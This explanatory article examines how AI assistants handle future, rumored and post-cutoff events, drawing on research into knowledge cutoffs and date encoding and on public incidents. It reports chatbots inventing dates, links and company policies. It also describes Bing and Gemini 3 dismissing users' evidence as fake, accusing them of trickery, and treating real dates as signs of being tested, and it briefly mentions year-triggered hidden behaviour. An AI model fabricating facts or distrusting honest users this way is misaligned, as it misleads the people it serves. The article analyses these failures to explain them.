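# How AI assistants should answer questions about scheduled or rumored future events

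## What makes a question about a coming event different?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about things that have not happened yet, or that they believe have not, such as the release of a phone, the start of a new law, or a film sequel that somebody mentioned online. An assistant's language model learned from text that ends at some date, and the question comes later, often by many months. The typical errors that result are inventing a release date, accepting a mistaken assumption in the question, denying an event that has already taken place, and getting the year wrong.

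An early and well-known case contains several of these errors. In February 2023, a user asked the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which had just opened to public testing, where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had been in cinemas since 16 December 2022, a little over eight weeks. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a blog post written that week, reproduces much of the conversation. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and would be released on 16 December 2022. Asked for the current date, it correctly gave 12 February 2023. The user objected that 2022 could not be in the future if it was already 2023. The chatbot then said that the date was 12 February 2022 and that the film would be out in about ten months. When the user mentioned a phone that showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus, and it ended by asking the user to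 apologize.

The screenshots came from one Reddit user. Willison considered whether they were a prank but decided they probably weren't. A report by The Verge, archived in the AI Incident Database, supports that judgment because the outlet's staff had recorded similar conversations.

The chatbot made at least four different errors here. It first gave a false denial, telling the user that a real event had not happened. It then put two dates in the wrong order. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, quotes the chatbot giving the date as 12 February 2023 and adding, "which is before December 16, 2022". Next, it replaced a correct date with a false one, which is fabrication, the statement of a specific detail that no source supports. It then correctly counted ten months from February to December. Finally, it dismissed the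 user's evidence and claimed to have better evidence.

Fortune (2023) reported that users had also seen Bing make the opposite mistake, writing about future events in the past tense. An internal date set one year too early would probably not explain both mistakes, so the chatbot seems to have lacked a reliable way to tell whether an event had already happened.

Microsoft responded by capping conversations at five turns, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. The cap might have prevented the quarrel, but it could hardly have prevented the first error, which came almost at the start. The product was only a week-old preview, but the conditions behind that first reply remain because they follow from how developers build language models.

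### Where the answer comes from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Developers gather text up to some date, train the model on it and then freeze the result. Stuff's *Here's the real reason your AI chatbot keeps getting things wrong* explains that the model is not updated with the news, however long people chat with it. Training is expensive, so developers do it in batches. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a technical obstacle to constant small updates, which is that further training on new text can damage what the model learned earlier.

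Text written before an event describes it in the future tense. People writing about the Avatar sequel in 2021 wrote that it would open, and a model trained on such sentences learns to produce more of them. The model's weights are fixed after training, so it can still produce "will open" after the film has opened. Users got Bing's chatbot to print its own instructions, which Willison also reproduced. According to these instructions, its internal knowledge ended sometime in 2021. That fits the first reply well, though an old web page in its search results could have led to the same sentence.

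A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or no information about the world. This date is imprecise for several reasons.

New collections of web pages contain a great deal of old text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) measured how well various models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023. It defines a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the date of the version the model predicted best. For models trained on one older dataset, this cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the data. But the RedPajama models, whose training data included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best predicted the 2019 versions. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that recent web crawls contained many old copies of the articles, and that the deduplication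 software had missed copies that differed slightly.

Training also happens in stages, which may end at different dates. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, had two such dates. On a scale from 0 to 2, its answers averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The middle score is harder to interpret because the model declined nearly half of those questions, so the score mixes what it had learned with what it was willing to state. Still, the knowledge of a model like this seems to taper off rather than stop at a single date.

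Anthropic gives two dates for its models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text through July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. This is likely because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the last months before any cutoff are thinly covered. That is a problem for announced dates, because a company's notice of a delay may appear in a handful of articles just before the cutoff, while hundreds of earlier ones give the original date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) rightly describes a stated cutoff as "more of a guideline than a guarantee".

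A developer can supply newer facts through the system prompt, the text placed before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the purpose as giving the model up-to-date information and encouraging certain behaviors. The most important facts here are the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. A sample prompt from OpenAI gives these as June 2024 and 28 June 2025, so the model can work out that it is missing about a year. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a post on the company's behalf explains that it added a cutoff sentence to the prompt of GPT-4o mini, one of its older small models, because the model was more likely to make mistakes about the previous year without it.

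The prompt can also contain news. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the 9 November system prompt for one of its current models, states that the company suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt notes that these events came after the training text ended, and instructs the model to confirm them rather than deny them.

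Web search adds the most, since it can bring in pages written yesterday. But it helps only if the model runs a search, and Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model may not recognize that a question depends on the date. When they asked a Llama model indirectly about lead levels in factory workers' blood, it relied on older American thresholds and left out a limit that the European Union had set in February 2024. That model had no search, but the example shows how little in a question may signal that a search is needed. Searching is not sufficient either. Bing's instructions called for a search whenever a user wanted information.

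### Three parts of time

The cutoff and the present date, meaning the date on which the user asks, divide time into three parts.

Events before the training cutoff have already happened, and the training text covers them, well or badly. A mistake about one of them is an ordinary factual error.

The gap period runs from the model's training cutoff to the present date. Its events have also happened, and the user may have seen them in the news, but they are not in the model's training data. Every model has a gap when it is released, and the gap grows each day after that. Claude Opus 5 has reliable knowledge to the end of May 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated 24 July, so nearly eight weeks were missing at the start. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026 and released it on 9 June, so more than four months were missing.

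After the present date comes the future proper, where nobody can know the outcome.

People easily confuse the gap period with the future because the model's training text covers neither. Someone already knows what happened in the gap period, so a search or a glance at the news can settle a question about it, and an assistant that answers "nobody knows yet" is wrong. For a future event, a search can find only the latest plan. An event also passes from the future into the gap period without any change in the model, as the release of the Avatar sequel did on 16 December 2022.

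### Event status

How much an assistant can claim also depends on how firmly an event is established. Five levels of event status are enough for most questions.

A *completed* event has taken place, and later reports confirm it. An *officially scheduled* event has a date set by someone with the authority to do so, such as the manufacturer or the legislature. An event is *announced without a date* when the responsible body has confirmed it but has not said when it will happen. A *rumored* event rests on leaks, unnamed sources or speculation, and nobody responsible has confirmed it. The last level is an event *without any source*, which the user mentions but which appears in neither the training text nor search results. The user may have invented it or misheard something, or it may be very recent.

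A model learns the status of a coming event as of its training cutoff. By the time a user asks, a scheduled release may have happened or been canceled, and a rumored event may have been officially announced.

A statement about a schedule can be true even if the scheduled event never happens. Suppose a company has published a March launch date for a product. "It is scheduled for March" is true today if the company has that plan, even if a factory burns down in February and the product never appears. But if the product doesn't launch in March, "It will happen in March" was false all along, however good the evidence for it was.

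When someone says that a train will leave at six, the listener knows that the time comes from a timetable and can judge how old the timetable is. A person who reads "it will be released in March" from an assistant cannot tell whether the sentence rests on an official date, a leak or nothing at all. "It is scheduled for March" is more careful, but it becomes false as soon as the company moves the date, which may have happened during the gap period. A sentence that includes the date of the plan stays true, such as "In January, the company gave March as the launch date."

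### An invented example: the Nova 4

Suppose someone is using an assistant on 6 December 2026. The assistant has no web search, and its knowledge cutoff is the end of May 2026, the same as Claude Opus 5's. The rest of this example is made up. In April 2026, a manufacturer announced that it would release a phone, the Nova 4, in October 2026. A law is due to take effect in January 2027. The manufacturer has not commented on rumors of a successor to the Nova 4.

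The user asks when the Nova 4 is coming out. The training text often says that it will be released in October, so that is the easiest answer to give. In May it would have been a slightly overconfident report of a plan, but in December it is wrong. If the phone came out on time, the release is already in the past, and if the manufacturer canceled it, there will be no release. If the manufacturer delayed the October 2026 launch, the answer would be right only if the new date were October 2027, and nothing the model has read supports that.

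A model that takes account of the date may change the tense and answer "it was released in October". This may well be true, but it is unsupported, because the only evidence is an announcement from April, which cannot show that the release took place. Paleka and colleagues give a real example. They asked GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, and it reported no public record of a meeting. When they changed the system prompt to put the cutoff in November, the model mentioned a planned meeting and then stated that the two had met on 15 November. This was correct, but newspapers had already discussed a possible visit in their October coverage, and Paleka and colleagues could not establish whether the meeting was in the model's training data or the model had inferred it from the plan. A user who sees only the answer has even less evidence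 to tell which.

"The Nova 4 is not out yet" is no better supported, and it repeats Bing's first error. The model can support saying that the manufacturer announced the phone in April for October 2026, that October has passed, and that it has no information on whether the release went ahead. In its prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic similarly tells the model not to confirm or deny claims it cannot check about events after May 2026.

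Both kinds of ignorance apply to the law, even though January 2027 is still in the future. The legislature may have postponed it in September, during the gap period, and the user could look that up in a minute. A court may also block it in the last week of December, which no one can look up on 6 December. An assistant that mentions only the second possibility, and tells the user that the future is uncertain, leaves out the possible postponement, which the user could check.

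For the successor phone, the model has rumors from before June and nothing official. Answering "It will come out next year" would present a rumor as a schedule. The more cautious-sounding "The manufacturer has not announced a successor" was correct at the end of May, but it also covers the six months since then, which the model has no information about.

All these judgments depend on the date of the question. If the user had asked on 6 June, October would have been in the future, and "it is scheduled for October" would have been a reasonable answer. The training text is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which applies. The assistant has to get the date from somewhere else, or guess it.

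## Do language models know today's date?

A language model has no clock, and its weights don't change after training, so they hold no information about how much time has passed since. Training does give the model an implicit current date, because text written in 2023 refers to 2023 as the present. Recent experiments suggest that training gives it two such dates, and that telling the model what year it is reliably changes only one of them.

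### Two measures of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University ran experiments comparing the year that models state with the year that the models' grammar implies.

The grammatical measure relies on verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will almost always continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "is" or "will". The researchers put in one year after another and added up the probability of the past forms ("was", "were") and of the present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). What they call the associative current year, here the tense year, is the smallest year *y* for which

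p(past | *y*) < p(present or future | *y*).

The present and future tenses count together because English often uses the present tense for scheduled events, as in "In 2025 there is an election". On average, the five verb forms account for over 90 percent of the next-word probability, so leaving out other words loses little.

The other measure comes from asking the model for the year directly, using ten different prompts, such as a request for a story that begins with the current year. The declarative current year, called the stated year here, is the rounded average of the ten answers.

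In 13 base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants, the tense year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the error to 0.75 years, although OLMo 2 7B then gave January 2029, five years after its data ends. When the tense year was wrong, it was mostly too early. Llama 3.1 8B has training data up to December 2023, but its tense year is 2022, so it tends to write about 2022 as if that year were still going on or yet to come. The cause is probably again the thin coverage of recent months, since much of the text that mentions 2022 was written before or during that year.

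Older methods estimated a model's cutoff from how well it predicts dated text. The usual score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the words that follow. Cheng and colleagues computed it for their monthly Wikipedia versions and for 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models whose web data ends in 2020, perplexity on the news articles began to climb early that year, as expected. They also found that a model's size hardly affected the estimated date.

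The Wikipedia version of this method is less accurate on newer models. Its average error on the same 13 models was 2.71 years. For the five models trained on the Pile, a public dataset from 2020, the estimate was six months early, while for the eight newer models it was about four years early on average. Old copies of Wikipedia in recent web crawls would produce this pattern. The comparison is a little unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who considered a large distance from the official cutoff a finding.

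Six other openings gave a shift from past to present tense similar to the one seen with "In [year] there". Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The party was fun in 2019". In these sentences, both tenses became more likely up to the cutoff and fell sharply after it. This pattern marks the cutoff well enough, but it is not a change of tense.

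The signal disappeared when the researchers replaced the year with a named event. They used 29 openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", for events from 2010 to 2028. The OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. Such an opening sounds like the start of a story about the past, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But the Bing chatbot also used the past tense for future events.

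Factual knowledge was also a poor guide to the year. When asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, the base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4 percent of the time. They gave a real but older answer 81 percent of the time, so a model's facts can be years more out of date than its grammar.

### Where the two years come from

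The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could follow both measures through training. OLMo 2 is trained first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, higher-quality one. The tense years of the two models were 2021 and 2022 after the first stage, and 2023 and 2024 after the second. The researchers then counted which tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the data. The counts implied 2020 for the web collection and 2024 for the smaller one, close to the models' tense years.

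The smaller model gave a consistent year only after fine-tuning. Before that, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of about 6 percent. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, in which 2023 was the most frequent year, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 percent.

To test whether the years in the examples caused this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without examples containing numbers of 1000 or more. The answers were still consistent with one another, but the year was now 2021, with a probability of only 19 percent. When the researchers instead added 200 to every year in the examples, the model's answer was 2223. Fine-tuning on question answering therefore makes the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model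 gives.

The researchers also looked for a representation of each year inside OLMo 2 7B. The model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied a single component of the numbers at the year from one run into the other. If this component determines the tense, the verb should follow the copied year, and it did across layers 4 to 22 of 32. Copying a random component gave the tense that fit the copied year in only 14 percent of pairs, the share in which both years called for the same tense.

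Switching off parts of the network, five layers at a time, showed which parts affected the probability of the stated year's first digits. These parts differed between the prompts "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The first word of the prompt often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. In the tense experiments, the same method had pointed clearly to the year itself.

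Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the two years come from different mechanisms. Their evidence for the tense mechanism is good, but their claim that the stated year has no consistent mechanism is weaker. They looked for one in a single model with four types of prompt and did not find it, and their more precise copying experiment covered only tense.

### What happens when a prompt gives the date?

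If the year a model states and its tense year are separate inside the model, changing one may not change the other. One experiment tested this by putting "The current year is ..." into the system prompt for each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 1B that had seen such a line during fine-tuning stated the right year for 94.6 percent of them, and a version without this training did so for 50.7 percent. The tense year matched the year in the prompt in only 1.7 and 1.4 percent of cases, respectively, and stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the prompt.

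These are very small models, so the researchers repeated the test on others, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Stated year correct | Tense year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
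| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

No model moved its tense year reliably, and Van Adrichem and colleagues read this as a failure across model families. But the largest Qwen model hit the exact target more than half the time, so the smallest OLMo model's 1.7 percent is not typical. In two models, the tense year followed the prompt more often than the stated year did, slightly in one and clearly in the other. The results for the two middle Qwen models show that size alone does not explain the differences.

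Training on shifted years did little better. The researchers made eight models, moving all years in the fine-tuning examples by a fixed amount for each, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The stated year came within one year of the target in all eight, but the tense year matched only once, for 2029. Shifts into the past had no effect on the tense year, which was 2020 for the targets 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017. Two shifts into the future brought the tense year near the target, to 2040 for 2041 and 2050 for 2058, but much of the pattern of tenses around those years was wrong. When the researchers scored each model's tenses over the whole range from 1900 to 2250, these two did worse than a model that gave both tenses equal odds in every year.

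Weight editing rewrites a small part of a trained model to change a particular fact. An edit aimed at the stated year hit all eight targets but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at tense came within six years of every target and hit five exactly, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The researchers report each edit separately. Combining the tense edit with a date in the system prompt might fix both years, and the results don't rule that out.

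This could explain why a model that is told the date still speaks of a past event as future. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot gave the correct date but treated December 2022 as still to come. If so, a date in the prompt changes the model's answer when someone asks for the year, but the model still uses "will" after a recent year because it learned that pattern from its training text.

The experiments do not establish that this happens in real conversations. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the models' next word after a fragment. They did not ask about events in the gap period, or check whether a model whose tense year is hard to shift makes more mistakes about them. A model writing a full reply can also compare two dates before it chooses a verb. Most of the 351 target years have little practical relevance, since an assistant usually has to move its date forward by only a year or two.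 (Researchers who ask a model to answer as of an earlier date need the opposite shift, which may be just as hard.) For the target 2029, six years after the data ends, the prompt produced exactly the right tense year in both small OLMo models, but for 2041 it produced 2024, so the 2029 match may have been luck.

A year in the question can strongly affect which fact a model recalls. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they cut the connections that carry information from the year to other words. The right answer became less likely when they cut the connections to the person's name in the early and middle layers, and also when they cut those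 to the last word from the middle layers on. The year therefore influences the answer both directly and through the model's representation of the player.

Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results show how models use a year to select a fact, not how often they succeed. The years they tested run from 2010 to 2020, well inside the training data. In the gap period, a model has no newer fact to select, even if it interprets the year correctly.

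### Date errors in public products

In late May 2025, when people asked Google whether it was 2025, the generated summaries above its search results, called AI Overviews, gave the year as 2024, according to Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025). This happened even though the summaries could draw on current web pages. BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025) reported that one answer cited a Wikipedia article whose first sentence stated that 2025 was the current year.

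The answers also varied with the question. Search Engine Land (2025) collected one that said it both was and wasn't 2025, and another that gave the date as 28 May 2024. When asked about Monday, Google correctly gave the date as 29 May 2025. A single wrong date setting probably wouldn't produce such a mixture. Android Authority (2025) noted in a follow-up that Google had corrected the year by 30 May, but Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) points out that the company did not reveal the cause.

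The best-known case involved Gemini 3, which Google released on 18 November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access a day early and told the model that it was 17 November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, gives the fullest account. The model's training data reportedly ended in 2024, and it accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. He showed it news articles, images and search results, but it dismissed them as AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of forgery in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model found the same news, accepted the date and apologized.

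The model accepted from its own search the same information it had rejected from Karpathy, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain its mistake. Some distrust of users is reasonable, since people do try to deceive chatbots, and the model had no independent way of checking before its search. Its error was treating a later year as so unlikely that forgery was the better explanation.

Less prominent users made similar complaints. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user reports that when they shared a picture from a security camera, the model responded that the year was wrong. Others disagreed about whether Google's software had previously supplied the date. In another thread, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user found that a coding agent had added made-up links to a website and then justified them on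 the grounds that 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several current, working links.

An assistant can give the current year correctly and still get the next year wrong, an error that drew attention in January 2026. In *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, Landymore (2026) asked several assistants whether 2027 was next year. AI Overviews correctly gave the current year as 2026, but said that next year was 2028 and that 2027 would follow it. On another occasion it gave the current year as 2025. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both began with "No" and then corrected themselves. Directly after its "No", Claude gave the full date, 15 January 2026, and said that next year would be 2027. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

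Claude had the date but at first failed to add one to the year. A likely reason is that these models wrote "No" before doing the calculation, and people wrote almost all of their training text before 2026, when "no" was the right answer to this question. If so, the error is related to the tense year, but neither Landymore nor anyone else in these reports has tested this.

A model that lacks the date needs a different fix from one that miscalculates with it. A developer can supply a missing date in the system prompt, but that would not have helped Claude, which needed to do the calculation before answering. Neither step is enough for a model that has the date and rejects it, as Gemini 3 did.

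### When a late date looks like a test

Some reports quote models that took a date after their cutoff as a sign that the situation was artificial. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a blog post from the week Gemini 3 was released, describes what happened when its author asked the model for help with a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In the lightly summarized reasoning that Google shows users, Gemini 3 treated that date as being in the future, doubted that GPT-5 existed, and decided to edit the newsletter as fiction.

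The problem persisted three months later, when another user quoted the model's reasoning about several ordinary questions in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model had search. Asked about the American vice president hosting a radio show, it described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and took the date in the prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. The user reports that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was wasted computation. But a model that takes the news for fiction may also treat its own answer as fiction. In one case, the model planned to present a forecast as current news.

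One commenter suggested that a model might reason this way as a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page is meant to take control of a model. Nobody outside Google can check that. Suspicion about dates is not absurd, since van Adrichem and colleagues mention earlier work in which changing the year in the prompt triggered hidden behavior.

A date after the training cutoff is poor evidence that a model is being tested. Real conversations always take place after the cutoff, and if tests usually do too, seeing such a date barely changes the odds that the conversation is a test. A model should expect the date to be a few months to a couple of years after its cutoff. A date before the cutoff, or thirty years after it, would be suspicious.

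### Estimating the date when nobody supplies it

Many assistants receive the current date. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes the date and time. But this prompt is for Anthropic's own website and apps, and developers who build other products on the model may leave the date out. Without it, the model can still make a better guess than assuming that today is its training cutoff date.

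The estimate has three ingredients, the knowledge cutoff, the delay before release and the time the model spends in service. If people use the model evenly over its service life, then

expected date = cutoff + release delay + half the time in service.

Claude Opus 5, for example, was released on 24 July 2026, 54 days after its cutoff of 31 May. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company will not retire it before 24 July 2027. The midpoint of that minimum year is 22 January 2027, nearly eight months after the cutoff.

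Opus 5's service life could be longer. The models that Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists as retired during 2026 had lasted about 12 to 25 months, counting from the dates in their names. If Opus 5 lasted 25 months, the middle of its service life would fall in August 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was still active at the start of December 2026, 21 months after its February 2025 cutoff.

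The assumption that use is spread evenly is questionable, however, because many people switch when a newer model comes out. Anthropic's retirement dates suggest that it released the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September 2026, 60 days after Opus 5. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all use of Opus 5 falls in those 60 days and the rest is spread evenly up to 24 July 2027.

| Assumption | Middle date | Chance that the year is 2026 | Chance that October 2026 is over |
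|---|---|---|---|
| Even use for 12 months | 22 January 2027 | 44% | 73% |
| Half of use in the first 60 days | 22 September 2026 | 67% | 43% |

The two assumptions give different most likely years, so answering "It is 2026" or "It is 2027" without qualification would be overconfident. Both place the present well after May 2026. On 9 November 2026, when Anthropic published a new version of the system prompt and the model was clearly still in use, a guess of "May 2026" would have been more than five months too early. One of the table's middle dates would have been off by about seven weeks, and the other by about eleven weeks in the opposite direction.

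A model also has less information for this estimate than a person reading Anthropic's website. Its release comes after its training text ends, so it must infer the release delay and service life from earlier models. It may also place its cutoff too early if its training text includes little about the last months before the cutoff. Both the tense year and the recall of recurring events were mostly too early. An estimate that starts from the latest events a model can easily recall should therefore be moved later still.

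A model that doesn't know the date cannot tell whether the launch month of the Nova 4, an invented phone due in October 2026, has passed. The chance that it has is 73 percent if the model's use is spread evenly over time and 43 percent if use is concentrated early. "It will be released in October" is a poor answer under either assumption because it treats the launch as certainly still to come.

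## Why do assistants make up release dates and product details?

An assistant that knows today's date can still give a launch date for a product that nobody has announced, often with a price and technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Bing AI Bots Hallucinate AMD 9950X3D, Nvidia RTX 5090 Ti* describes a 2023 test in which the site's editor Avram Piltch asked chatbots to choose between computer parts that did not exist. The names were plausible next steps in real product lines. For example, Nvidia's best graphics card at the time was the RTX 4090, and Piltch asked about an RTX 5090 Ti.

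Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, recommended this card over an equally fictional one from AMD. It priced the Nvidia card at $2,499 and the AMD card at $1,999, and said the Nvidia card was harder to find. Its table gave the AMD card 16,384 CUDA cores, which only Nvidia's cards have. For an invented AMD processor, the Ryzen 9 9950X3D, Bard listed a quarter of the existing model's cache memory and added shopping links that led to unrelated pages. Microsoft's Bing Chat compared the same processor with an invented Intel one, the Core i9-15900K. The specifications it gave for both exactly matched those of the current models, and one of its sources was Tom's Hardware's own comparison of those models.

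Bard did better with phones. Piltch asked about the iPhone 18 and Galaxy S27 when the iPhone 14 and Galaxy S23 were current. Bard usually replied that the phones had not come out yet, but went on to predict which would be faster and list "rumored specs". The chatbots also correctly responded that *Star Wars Episode 11* and *Fast and Furious 13* did not exist yet.

Piltch's explanation, that the models know the latest real version of some products, seems plausible. Phones and film sequels are mostly numbered in sequence, and a lot of text discusses which is the newest and what might come next. Part numbers are harder to put in order. The name 9950X3D doesn't indicate a future product, and the web has many nearly identical comparisons of such parts.

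But the type of product can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots disagreed about the same phones. Bing treated both as real and cited three articles about current models. Google's experimental AI search also treated the iPhone 18 as real, after finding pages about it on two websites. ChatGPT declined to compare the invented products it was asked about, saying its training data ended in 2021. Bing and Google's search apparently took details about a nonexistent product from the pages they retrieved. This was one journalist's informal test, and its questions assumed the products existed. False-premise benchmarks measure more systematically how often assistants accept such assumptions.

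### Invented deadlines, elections and policies

Newer tests have looked at election information, where a wrong date can keep someone from voting. In October 2026, the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for a nonprofit. McQue reported on the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the figures. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 percent, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

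Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

An earlier study, States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, had much better results. It tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and again in early 2026, with questions that included registration and election dates. Error rates fell from 8.2 percent for ChatGPT and 6.9 percent for Google to zero for both, although the answers were often incomplete. The two studies differ partly because Claude and Copilot, which States United did not test, produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the October study. But ChatGPT's error rate also differed,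 at one in ten in the October study and zero in States United's second test. This may be partly because States United counted verifiable factual errors, while the October figure also includes outdated information.

Web search can pass one model's fabrications on to another. The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides that chatbots had written for the 2026 midterms, and the false information in them usually came from AI-generated websites. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a Senate race that was not on the ballot.

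Many wrong dates are probably outdated rather than invented. In July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions, on topics such as laws, prices and discontinued products, had recently changed, and the assistants gave outdated answers to these about one time in six. They did not invent any changes, though the other six questions gave them few chances to. If an assistant gives a voter a registration deadline that is too late, the date could therefore be left over from an earlier election. It would mislead the voter as much as an invented date, but a newer source would correct it, whereas a model that invents dates needs to stop guessing.

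Some false answers are clearly invented. In April 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor asked its support chatbot about being logged out when switching computers. The chatbot replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. Fisher (2025), in *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*, reports that Cursor had no such rule. Customers announced on Reddit that they were canceling, and the company took three hours to correct the answer. It was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. The false reply was plausible because many software subscriptions do limit the number of devices.

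Such a mistake can also cost the company money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy full-price tickets and claim a bereavement refund afterward. He paid more than $1,600 instead of about $760, and in February 2024 a small claims court ordered the airline to compensate him.

### How a pattern turns into a date

The Nova 4, the invented phone from the earlier example, can show how an assistant makes up a date. Suppose the Nova 2 and Nova 3 both came out in October, and a user asks when the Nova 5 will be released.

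The name "Nova 5" continues the series, so it gives the model no sign of a problem. In the training text, answers to questions like this usually contain a date, because people rarely write an article when they have no date to report. The model is therefore likely to begin with something like "The Nova 5 will be released in". A month, a season or a year almost always follows those words, and the earlier launches make October the most likely month. Once the model has written "October", it continues with whatever usually follows a launch month, such as a price a little above last year's.

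A model can produce a release date or product name by extending a pattern, even if nothing has been announced. The result is in effect an estimate, but it looks exactly like a report of official information. The estimate may be right. For example, the names Ryzen 9 9950X3D and Core i9-15900K fit their makers' earlier naming patterns equally well. AMD released the 9950X3D in March 2025, but Intel changed its naming scheme and the 15900K never appeared.

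Patterns help much less with the exact day. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze "arbitrary facts", which nobody can work out from other facts. Their main example is a birthday. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn.

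Kalai and colleagues prove a link between producing false statements and failing to recognize them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Then, approximately,

share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of the list it sorts wrongly.

If a model has never read a person's birthday, its probabilities are little help in telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. These results assume that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which is the aim of pretraining. An unannounced launch date is even harder than a rare birthday because there is no true date for the model to have read.

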